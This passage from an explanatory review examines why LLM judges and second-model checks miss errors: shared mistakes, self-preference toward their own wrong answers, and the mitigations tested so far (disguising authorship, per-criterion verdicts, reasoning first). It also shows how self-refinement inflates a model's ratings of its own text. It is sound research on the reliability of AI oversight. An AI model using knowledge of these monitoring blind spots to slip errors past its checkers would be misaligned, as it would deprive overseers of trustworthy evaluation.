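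The value of a second model depends on how many mistakes the two share. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and the second objects whenever it would have chosen a different option:

| The models' mistakes | Errors the second model lets through | Right answers it objects to |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | About 1 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| The same wrong answer on 12 questions | At least 12 of 20 | At most 8 of 80 |

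Models that make similar mistakes flag fewer correct answers as wrong, so the check can look reliable even when it misses most errors. In the substitution test by Roytburg and colleagues, judges often preferred other models' wrong answers to right ones, which suggests that the problem is common.

A different model can be more overconfident about an answer than the model that wrote it. In a side experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini was more overconfident about GPT's code patches than GPT was.

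### Disguising the author

If judges favor text they recognize as their own, disguising it should make them fairer. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng tested this with five models that answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. They focused on cases where the judge had chosen a wrong option and its rival had chosen the right one.

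Replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognize the answer as its own and more likely to choose the correct answer. The same edits affected judges much less when both answers came from other models. In 500 comparisons, people rated the original and edited versions as equal in quality. These results fit the recognition account. They also fit the familiarity account, because an unexpected synonym makes a text less predictable to the model that wrote it.

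Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. If style were the main reason judges preferred their own answers, whether through recognition or familiarity, this should have reduced the preference. Instead, the preference grew, and the judges became better at picking out their own answers. They seem to have favored the answer they agreed with and identified it as their own. A judge may also weaken an answer it disagrees with while paraphrasing it, which would also lead it to favor its own.

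To test whether judges prefer their own writing or their own earlier choice, Mahbub and Feng paired the rival's right option with an explanation written by the judge, and the judge's wrong option with one written by the rival. The three stronger models became more likely to choose the right option, while the two weaker ones became more likely to keep their wrong option. They conclude that stronger models prefer their own writing even when it contradicts their earlier choice. But stronger models may also write more convincing explanations, and judges that chose the option with the better explanation would produce both results.

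The substitution test further weakens the case for disguising answers when the judge is a small model. Roytburg and colleagues report that, on these questions, Llama 4 Scout favored its own wrong answers 6 to 8 points more than another model's wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B favored their own wrong answers less than other models', so they had no excess preference that disguising the answers could remove.

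### Changing how the judge decides

Yang and colleagues left the texts unchanged but had the judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on most criteria won overall. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average in four judges that strongly favored their own answers, but required more computation.

Most of that gain came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The average reduction for the other three models was therefore only about 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers averaged. Yang and colleagues think that separate verdicts stop one appealing feature, such as a familiar format, from influencing the whole judgment. They did not vary such features, so the explanation is untested.

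Asking a judge to reason before its verdict is less dependable, and in the same experiment it sometimes raised the bias slightly. When Roytburg and colleagues had judges reason first on MATH500, Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B still preferred their own wrong answers to right ones in about 46% of cases, 8 to 19 percentage points more often than they preferred other models' wrong answers. A judge's reasoning can repeat the mistake that led to its answer. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests, which suggests that practice in revising mistakes matters more than an instruction to explain a verdict.

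### Repeated self-refinement

In self-refinement, a model repeatedly criticizes and revises its own text. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wenda Xu and others, *Pride and Prejudice*, which found that self-refinement amplifies the model's bias toward its own output. The revisions made the text more fluent, but the model also overrated it by a wider margin.

The optimizer's curse can produce such an increase by itself. If a model rates equally good versions of a text 20 points too high or too low at random, and keeps the one it rates highest out of *n*, its average overrating is

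$$20\,\bigl(1 - 2^{\,1-n}\bigr) \text{ points}.$$

That is 10 points for two versions and 17.5 for four, so the overrating grows with each round even if the text doesn't improve.

The model may also have a consistent preference for a certain style or a false belief, and revise the text to match. Researchers could separate these causes from random errors by having the same model rate the final version again in a new prompt. If random errors had inflated the first rating, the new one should be lower, but a consistent preference or a false belief would keep it high. Researchers could then detect the error only by comparing the rating with known answers or with the rating of a judge that does not share the mistake.
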